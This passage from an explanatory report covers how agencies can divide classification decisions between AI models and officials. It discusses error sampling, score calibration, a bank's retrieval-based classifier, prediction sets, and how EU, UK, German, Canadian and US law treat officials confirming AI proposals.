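| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

By the same method, the ten or so disagreements among State's 2,037 checked releases put the disagreement rate below about 0.8 per cent.

The number of decisions the model has issued barely affects these limits, so a large agency doesn't need a much larger sample than a small one. But it should consider how many people the remaining errors affect, because an error rate just under 1 per cent could still mean nearly 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

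The calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only half, as often happened when verifiers inspected a colleague's codes, finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 2 per cent. Checkers should therefore classify the sampled cases without seeing the model's answer.

A sample from all issued cases provides little information about rare categories. If 1 per cent of decisions are refusals, a sample of 300 will contain about three, and the model could get a third of refusals wrong without the agency noticing. The agency should draw a separate sample of 300 refusals, or have officials decide every refusal if there are few enough.

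### Scores that are not probabilities

The threshold formula uses the probability that the model is right, but the model's confidence score may not match that probability. A score is calibrated if it does, so that the model is right in 90 per cent of the cases it scores at 90 per cent. Suppose a model reports 95 per cent confidence in cases where it is right only 85 per cent of the time. These cases would pass the 92 per cent threshold, and the model would issue the decisions at an average cost of $30 each, when an official would have cost $16.

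Language models' scores are often unreliable in this way. Insee's models, for example, gave similar scores to right and wrong answers. Jayawardena's *Retrieval-Augmented Case-Based Reasoning for Trustworthy Document Understanding at Scale*, a summary of doctoral research with a waste management company, also concludes that language models' scores are not calibrated. The probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces are a poor substitute for calibrated scores. Jayawardena's documents can belong to several categories at once, and the best threshold ranged from below 0.1 for some categories to above 0.7 for others. A single threshold would therefore be too strict for some categories and too lenient for others.

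His remedy is to set a separate threshold for each new document, based on the scores the model gave to similar documents whose categories people have already confirmed. This beat the best fixed threshold in 74.3 per cent of 175 combinations of model and dataset. An agency with an archive of checked cases could try this, although the results would depend on those cases having been classified correctly.

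An agency can also use a badly calibrated score if it measures how accurate the model is at each score level. It would take a sample of cases, group them by score, and have experts classify them. If the model is right in 85 per cent of the cases it scored at 0.95, the agency should use 85 per cent in the formula. State similarly chose its thresholds using the model's error rate on test cases. The method only works if higher scores go with more accurate answers, which was hardly true of Insee's models.

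The agency should measure accuracy separately for the cases closest to the threshold. Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, and 15 of those errors are among the 100 cases with the lowest scores. Its accuracy is 98 per cent overall but only 85 per cent in those 100 cases, so officials should decide them.

### A bank's three-stage system

The best-documented recent example of such a split in a retrieval-based classifier comes from a bank. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a system that sorts trade finance documents into 80 categories, many of them nearly the same. Like many government agencies, the bank has confidential documents and few reviewers. The system works in three stages.

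1. A search finds similar documents that already have a category, using keywords, meaning and the image of the page. These documents vote, with closer matches counting for more. If one category gets at least 67.5 per cent of the vote, the system issues it.
2. Otherwise, a language model on the bank's own computers reads the document, the closest matches and the category descriptions. If the search found two categories that people have often had to correct, the prompt also lists words that tell them apart. The system issues the model's answer if its confidence is high enough and the category was among the search results.
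3. A person classifies whatever is left. The system adds the corrected document to its collection and gives it more weight if the search had ranked the right category low. Nobody has to retrain a model.

The system processed 30,233 documents and sent 1,945 of them, or 6.4 per cent, to a person. Reviewing them took one person about six working days. The share that needed a person fell from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent as the collection grew.

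On a separate test of 1,714 documents, HIRA's accuracy rose from 88.0 per cent before any corrections to 92.7 per cent after all 1,945. The language model alone scored 82.4 per cent. Tian and colleagues emphasise a larger gain in the F1 score averaged over all categories, from 0.62 for the language model alone to 0.85 for HIRA after the corrections. HIRA already scored 0.79 before it was corrected, so the corrections account for only about a quarter of that gain.

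The corrections also helped common categories more than rare ones.

| Categories | Share of documents | F1 before corrections | F1 after corrections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 most common | about 60% | 0.950 | 0.976 |
| 25 in the middle | about 30% | 0.836 | 0.904 |
| 38 rarest | about 10% | 0.695 | 0.701 |

If an agency has a long list of rarely used codes, its officials' corrections probably won't fix the model's errors on them quickly. Tian and colleagues report HIRA's accuracy on the whole test set but not on the documents it issued without review, and the second figure is the one an agency would most need. HIRA misclassified 7.3 per cent of the test documents and sent only about 6 per cent of incoming documents to a person, so it must be issuing some of its errors without review, and probably most of them.

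Tian and colleagues found that small language models asked for a numerical confidence score tended to answer 0.95, the threshold shown in their prompt. Replacing the number with five ordered levels spread the answers out. An agency should keep the threshold out of the prompt and be suspicious if many scores fall exactly on it.

In tests on a public set of scanned documents, the language model's threshold mattered much more than the search's. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increased the share of documents people had to correct from 13 to 25 per cent and the average F1 score from 0.91 to 0.94. Making the search threshold stricter sent more documents to the language model but hardly changed either figure.

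HIRA decides where to send a document only after searching. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) suggests that deciding earlier is difficult. It describes a search system in which 72.2 per cent of real queries did not need a language model's help, so predicting which ones did would have saved a lot of computing. Its developers tried four kinds of prediction method, from simple to complex. All fell well short of the best possible routing, and they did even worse on queries from real users. The search results seem to contain much of the information needed to judge whether a case is difficult.

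### Changing cases and harder work

A split that works at first can fail as the incoming cases change, a problem known as drift. The right answers can change too. State's model was trained on cables from 1995 and 1996, but the 1998 cables covered new topics, and what counted as sensitive had changed by 2023. In response, the department had people review some of the new cables and retrained the model on their decisions. HIRA can gradually give old documents less weight, though Tian and colleagues warn that the right speed depends on how quickly an organisation's documents change.

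A confidence score may not reveal drift, so an agency should also regularly audit a sample of issued cases. If it audits 300 cases a month and the error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, it should find about nine errors a month instead of three.

The split also changes officials' work, because they see mostly the cases that are difficult for the model. Charlston says many of the cables the model could not decide in the 1997 test were ambiguous, and that experts might need more information or reach different conclusions about them. Officials will err more often on such cases than on ordinary ones. If they err in 5 per cent of all cases but 25 per cent of the difficult ones, the threshold for the difficult ones falls from 92 to 72 per cent. An agency that used the overall error rate would send officials some cases that the model is more likely to get right.

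Lowering the threshold is not always the best response. If a case is difficult because a fact is missing, an official who has time to make a phone call may get it right. Each review then takes longer, but e falls. An agency should therefore measure the time and error rate for the cases officials receive, and not expect them to decide as many per day as before.

Officials might also lose practice if the model handles the routine cases. Someone who rarely sees an ordinary claim may find it harder to notice what is unusual about a strange claim, and new staff would have no easy cases to learn from. The agency would discover this when the model fails and officials have to take over all the work. It could reduce the risk by mixing randomly chosen routine cases into each official's queue without marking them. If officials decide these cases before the model's category takes effect, they can also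 serve as the audit sample.

### Letting the official choose from a reliable shortlist

A threshold gives each case to either the model or the official, whereas a prediction set divides the work within a case. The model narrows the scheme to a set of categories that contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 95 per cent of the time, and the official chooses from that set.

The agency first needs a calibration set, a sample of cases whose right category it knows. Suppose it has 99 of them and wants the shortlist to contain the right category 95 per cent of the time. It would follow these steps:

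1. For each of the 99 cases, subtract the probability the model gave the right category from 1. A high result means the model thought the right category unlikely.
2. Put the results in order and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For each new case, include every category to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 12 per cent.

For the soft toy with an alarm clock in it, the model might give "toy" 55 per cent, "clock" 30 per cent and every other category less than 12 per cent. The customs officer would then choose between toy and clock. The set would probably contain one category for an ordinary teddy bear and might contain five for a poorly described product.

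This method, called conformal prediction, does not need calibrated scores, because it uses known cases to find how low the model's probability for the right category can be. Poor scores only make the sets larger. But the 95 per cent is an average, so the sets could omit the right category much more often when that category is rare. That average also holds only while new cases resemble those in the calibration set, so drift affects this method too.

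Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested prediction sets with 2,751 people recruited online. Participants classified 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the model was right 84.8 per cent of the time. Some participants had to choose a category from the prediction set, while others could also select "Other" and then pick any category.

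Participants who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose outside it, at every set length that gave reasonably good results. This is surprising, because having to choose from the set guaranteed a wrong answer whenever it omitted the right category. Participants who could choose outside the set could have gotten those cases right, but they presumably also chose outside it when it contained the right category. Except on the easiest pictures, people did better with shorter sets, as long as the right category was still included. An agency therefore has to balance the ease of choosing from a short set against the lower risk that a long one omits the right category.

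The experiment involved one simple task and no experts. Trained officials may be better at recognising when the right category is missing, and they can look up rules that a photograph doesn't show. Still, the results are a reason to test a restricted list before assuming that more freedom produces better decisions.

A restricted list can also force an official to abandon a right answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how an agency could estimate how often this would happen before it introduces the system. It would record officials' unaided decisions on cases with known answers, then work out which categories the sets would have offered:

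harm = share of cases in which the official was right alone and the set omits the right category

Suppose officials working alone are right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the sets omit the right category in 50, including 30 that the officials had right. The estimated harm is those 30 cases, or 3 per cent. An agency that would accept no more than 1 per cent could add categories to the sets until the estimate fell to that level.

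The estimate assumes that officials who choose correctly from a long list would never go wrong with a shorter one that still contains the right category. Nobody can verify this, because the same person can't decide the same case afresh under both conditions. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker, testable assumption that shorter lists make people more accurate on average, but it gives only a range for the harm. In this example, the upper limit adds the 180 cases in which officials working alone were wrong even though the set contains the right answer, so the harm could be anywhere from 3 to 21 per cent.

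Data from two studies with human participants show a trade-off between accuracy and harm. The sets of options that give the highest accuracy overall may also prevent some officials from choosing right answers they would have chosen alone, so the people whose cases they decide may get wrong decisions. For an occupation code, an agency could reasonably use the most accurate sets. For a benefit claim, it could let officials choose an answer outside the list but send those cases to a second official, who would decide without seeing the list or the first official's choice.

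## What does the law require of the person who decides?

The law sometimes limits which of these arrangements an agency can choose. It may forbid a system from issuing a category, or allow this only if the person affected can ask for a human review. It may also treat a category as the system's decision even though an official confirmed it. Few of the rules specify how much an official must do for a decision to count as theirs, so it helps to test the rules on a hypothetical case.

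A woman with a back injury claims a disability benefit and submits 30 pages of evidence. A retrieval-augmented AI assistant reads the file, cites the eligibility rule and proposes "not eligible" because it classifies her as fit for work. An official with full authority to overrule the assistant confirms the refusal after 40 seconds, a pace at which one official could decide 630 claims in a seven-hour day.

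### When a proposal is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for that person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a benefit clearly has legal effects. Coding someone's occupation for statistics does not, because nothing happens to that person as a result. A company's tariff code usually falls outside the GDPR, which protects data about people.

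It is hard to say what "solely" means when someone else acts on the system's output. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

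The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a "determining role". Otherwise, companies could avoid the law by splitting the work. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

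According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were automatic or that refusing credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers. The dispute was over whether a score could be a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved to answer it. How heavily someone relies on a score is therefore a question of fact, and the answer may differ between offices.

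It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers an assistant and an official in the same agency. One argument for applying it is that an agency could otherwise escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". An argument against is that SCHUFA involved separate organisations, and the Court was partly worried that neither could give the woman an explanation. A benefits agency has both the file and the assistant's output, so it should be able to explain a refusal unless a supplier keeps the system's workings secret. The Court also did not say how much checking by the bank's staff would have made the score merely preparation for the bank's decision.

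A high confirmation rate would not settle who made the decisions either, because the assistant may be right nearly every time. The agency would need evidence of what officials do, such as whether they open the file and how many planted errors they correct. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The official in the invented case has the authority but cannot have considered 30 pages in 40 seconds, so a court could well find that the assistant made the decision.

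That would not automatically make the refusal unlawful. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A public agency will normally need a law, since a claimant who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent freely. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, that law must include safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and challenge the decision. The agency must also use appropriate statistical methods and take steps to minimise errors.

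Without such a law, the agency would break a prohibition that applies whether or not the claimant objects. The woman's evidence is also medical, and automated decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. If the refusal counts as automated, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

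### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to its intended purpose, so an agency cannot avoid the Act just by having an official confirm the system's output. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discusses one of them, evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, including granting or denying them. Evaluating the woman's claim is clearly such a use.

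Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the four kinds of task that can qualify, provided the system poses no significant risk of harm:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment
- a preparatory task for an assessment

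The first of these can cover some classification. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of sorting documents into predefined categories. A tool that labels the woman's attachments "payslip" or "medical report" might therefore be exempt, but one that classifies her as "not eligible" would not be.

The European Commission's draft guidelines leave an agency little room to argue that its assistant only prepares the official's decision. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the exemptions are to be read narrowly, and according to Cuatrecasas they do not apply to part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. An agency could not, for instance, split its assistant into a search tool, a summariser and a scoring tool and claim that each one only prepares the case. Freshfields notes that components that are truly separate and purely procedural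 may still be exempt.

The exemptions are also unavailable if a system on the list profiles people, as Burns Media explains in a guide to the Act. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health, economic situation or performance at work. An assistant that judges whether a claimant is fit for work is profiling her, but a program that only checks whether she signed the form is not. It is less clear whether comparing her declared income with a legal limit counts as evaluating her economic situation.

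An agency may want officials to decide first and a tool to look for anomalies in the finished decisions, so that the tool doesn't influence the official's first judgement. If the tool works by assessing the claimants again, it profiles them and is high-risk, even if it otherwise seems to fit the third exemption. The Act then gives the agency no relief, although this arrangement may protect claimants better than having officials confirm a tool's proposals.

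A supplier that relies on an exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026, is neither final nor binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If a supplier markets a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. A single line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. If the supplier has properly excluded them and an agency uses the chatbot for eligibility decisions anyway, the agency may take on the supplier's legal duties, which are much heavier than those of an ordinary user. This could happen without the agency planning for it, for example if a caseworker regularly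 pastes files into the chatbot.

### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

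These requirements concern what the overseer must be able to do. The Act does not set a minimum review time or a share of errors that officials must catch, and it does not require them to reach their own view before seeing the proposal. A supplier could therefore provide clear explanations and an easy way to override, and officials could still confirm refusals in 40 seconds. The agency's position would be weaker if its own targets left no time to read the file, because officials would then be unable to judge when to use their authority to override. It is not yet known how regulators will treat such a case.

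Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because people in experiments often miss errors in advice they have seen. An agency that wanted evidence of effective oversight would have to do more than the Act's wording requires and test its officials.

None of these duties applies to the woman's case yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, which include benefit assistants. The date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, is now 2 August 2028. A benefits agency in late 2026 must comply with the GDPR but not yet with Article 14.

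Systems already in use may have longer to comply. According to the European Commission, older high-risk systems are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The draft defines an older system as one in use before 2 August 2026, a date from the original timetable, so agencies should check the amended Act before relying on it.

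The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes it easier to check for discrimination. Agencies that want to know whether an assistant refuses more people from one ethnic group need data on ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. Suppliers of high-risk systems could already process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems. It cites tools that assess applications for permits and licences as an example of where bias can exclude people.

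### Britain, Germany and Canada

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a system may make most significant decisions about people without an official, provided the agency informs them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

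The Act does not set a minimum time for human involvement to count as "meaningful". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long held that the involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. On that view, the 40-second confirmation looks like an automated decision. Because the claim depends on health data, the agency would then have to meet the stricter limits as well as offer the safeguards.

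Whether German law allows automation depends more on the kind of judgement involved. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A decision to charge a fixed fee could meet this test, but a decision about whether someone deserves an exception could not. Green's table similarly leaves decisions that need discretion to officials.

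For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. Thirty pages of medical evidence seems a good reason to involve an official. But both German provisions concern fully automated decisions, and an official did confirm this one. It is uncertain whether such a brief confirmation is enough to take a case outside them, and Article 22 of the GDPR also applies.

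Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which rates the system's likely impact from level I to level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

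The levels reflect how serious the effects are and how easily they can be reversed. A department might assign level II if the woman could appeal and receive back payments within weeks, but level III seems more likely if she would go without income for months. The refusal would then be lawful only if the official made the final decision, and it is again unclear whether a 40-second confirmation counts as making it.

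All of these rules have exceptions and change over time, so an agency would need its lawyers to check the wording in force.

### The "principal basis" test in the United States

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services.

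The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include deciding claims for critical federal benefits, reviewing whether people remain eligible, detecting benefit fraud and imposing penalties. Enforcing export controls is also on the list. For every high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, and monitor it afterwards
- assess its effects, have someone outside the development team review the assessment, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk
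- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The memorandum does not require an official to decide each case. An agency could let a model deny benefits if it met these conditions and no other law prohibited it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they complied, and must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and small, temporary pilots are exempt.

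A claimant also cannot enforce these rules, because the memorandum creates no rights for the public. It covers only federal agencies and excludes systems that merely follow rules written by people. Michigan's fraud system would have been excluded on both grounds, because it was a state system built on fixed logic trees. The EU's AI Act also excludes automated systems that do not meet its definition of AI, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind.

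If the woman's claim were for a federal benefit, the agency would have to presume that the assistant was high-impact. It could rebut that presumption by recording in writing that the assistant's output was not a principal basis for the refusal. That would be hard to defend if the official confirmed the output in 40 seconds without reading the evidence, because the official would have had little other basis for refusing the claim.

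The wording supports this reading. The test refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and the model's output can still be one when the official's judgement is another. Vought also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not there is human oversight. However, under a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The agency could argue this much more convincingly if the official had read the file and reached a view before looking at the proposal.

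However, the presumption has a weakness because it applies to listed uses only where AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is also the main question an agency has to answer. An agency can therefore reject both the presumption and the label by finding that the output is not a principal basis. The agency makes that finding itself, though it must publish a summary of its reasons.

### How agencies label their systems

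Agencies have applied the test very differently. The table shows their 2025 lists of AI uses, as reported in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

| Agency | Uses labelled high-impact |
|---|---:|
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | 2 of nearly 450 |
| NASA | 1 of 425 |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | 23% |
| Department of Justice | 36% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 59% |

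Some of this variation is to be expected, because NASA decides few benefit claims while Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and pays disability benefits. The HHS figures are harder to explain, since the definition of high-impact use includes effects on human health. FedScoop found no proof that HHS had mislabelled anything, and the department did not answer its questions. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the figures deserved scrutiny because the department's total number of AI uses had risen sharply while its number of high-impact uses had not.

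Two of the HHS tools show how fine the distinctions can be. One, built with the company Palantir, extracts parents' details from notices about children whom border officials have separated from their families. HHS had labelled it safety-impacting the year before, under the previous administration's similar rules. HHS now says the tool only extracts data and checks that the notices are complete, so its output is not a principal basis for any decision. This argument resembles the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, and it is reasonable as long as staff would notice if the tool extracted the wrong parent's details.

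The other tool processes reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. In 2024 HHS said it recommended which reports staff should deal with first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking for gaps. Removing the label may be justified if the tool no longer ranks reports. If it still does, the label should have stayed, because staff were receiving hundreds of reports a day and the ranking would determine which child they heard about first.

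HHS also plans to have generative AI make "the first cut at scoring" essays by applicants for nursing scholarships, and did not list this use as presumed high-impact. The tool was not yet in use, but if a person reads only the essays that score well, the AI's score could determine the outcome for everyone else, much as a low SCHUFA score did for loan applicants.

### Does human review take a tool out of the class?

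DHS labels far more of its AI uses high-impact than HHS does, but critics say it has left out some of the most important. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department keeps immigration enforcement tools out of the high-impact category by pointing to the people who review their output. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and wrote in a personal capacity.

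Her main example is a network of surveillance towers at the border. Software in the towers detects moving objects, classifies each one as likely or unlikely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS leaves the towers out of the class because, it says, the software only alerts agents when it detects the kind of thing it was trained to find. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. In her view, the software's classification is the principal basis for sending armed officers to a particular place, and even an encounter with them can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

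The memorandum covers actions as well as decisions, and "significant" effects as well as legal ones. This weakens an argument DHS could make, that sending a patrol is not a decision about anyone's rights. On that argument, the alert resembles a phone call from a member of the public, because agents can see when they arrive whether the "person" is a cow, and they decide for themselves whether to stop or arrest someone. But the memorandum also recognises that software can create risks by silently failing to act. Checking alerts does not address that risk, because no alert sends agents to the people the tower did not flag.

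Froude also claims more broadly that officials cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. The experiments on automation bias support a version of this claim, but the claim does not prove that every output is a principal basis. A weather forecast may influence a patrol without being the main reason for it. If any influence were enough, the word "principal" would have no effect, and almost every tool that an official consults about someone's rights would be high-impact.

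A workable test for whether an output is a principal basis for a decision is what the official would have done without it. Agents would probably not have gone to that spot without the tower's alert, so the alert seems to be a principal basis for sending them there, but not necessarily for an arrest. In the benefits case, an official who refuses a claim they would have approved after reading the file has in effect let the assistant refuse it. Agencies could estimate how often this happens by having officials decide a sample of claims without the assistant. The memorandum does not require this, and for now each agency applies the test to itself.

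### A customs ruling on suggested codes

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) addressed a related question about private companies in ruling HQ 350722 of 16 January 2026 (identified in Finn, 2026, *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*). The ruling concerns an unnamed foreign platform that connects importers with customs brokers. Importers can enter a product's name, material and use, and an AI tool suggests tariff codes. The platform has no broker's licence, and in the United States only licensed brokers may conduct "customs business" for others, which includes preparing any part of a document meant for filing with CBP.

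According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP decided that the platform may suggest codes of up to six digits as general information, unconnected to an actual or planned shipment. It may not suggest eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who have hired a broker through the platform to file their paperwork, because CBP considers that such suggestions tell customers and brokers how to complete the documents.

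The ruling resembles SCHUFA in treating the platform's suggestion as legally relevant even though a licensed broker files the entry and could choose a different code. But CBP's reason was to protect a licensing system, and it did not judge whether the tool was accurate or whether brokers relied on it too much. An unlicensed human adviser who supplied the same ten-digit code would presumably have the same problem.

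The ruling also does not address how CBP itself may use AI. US law directs the customs service to fix the final classification but does not specify that an official must do so personally in each case. Whether a model could fix it on the agency's behalf is unsettled.
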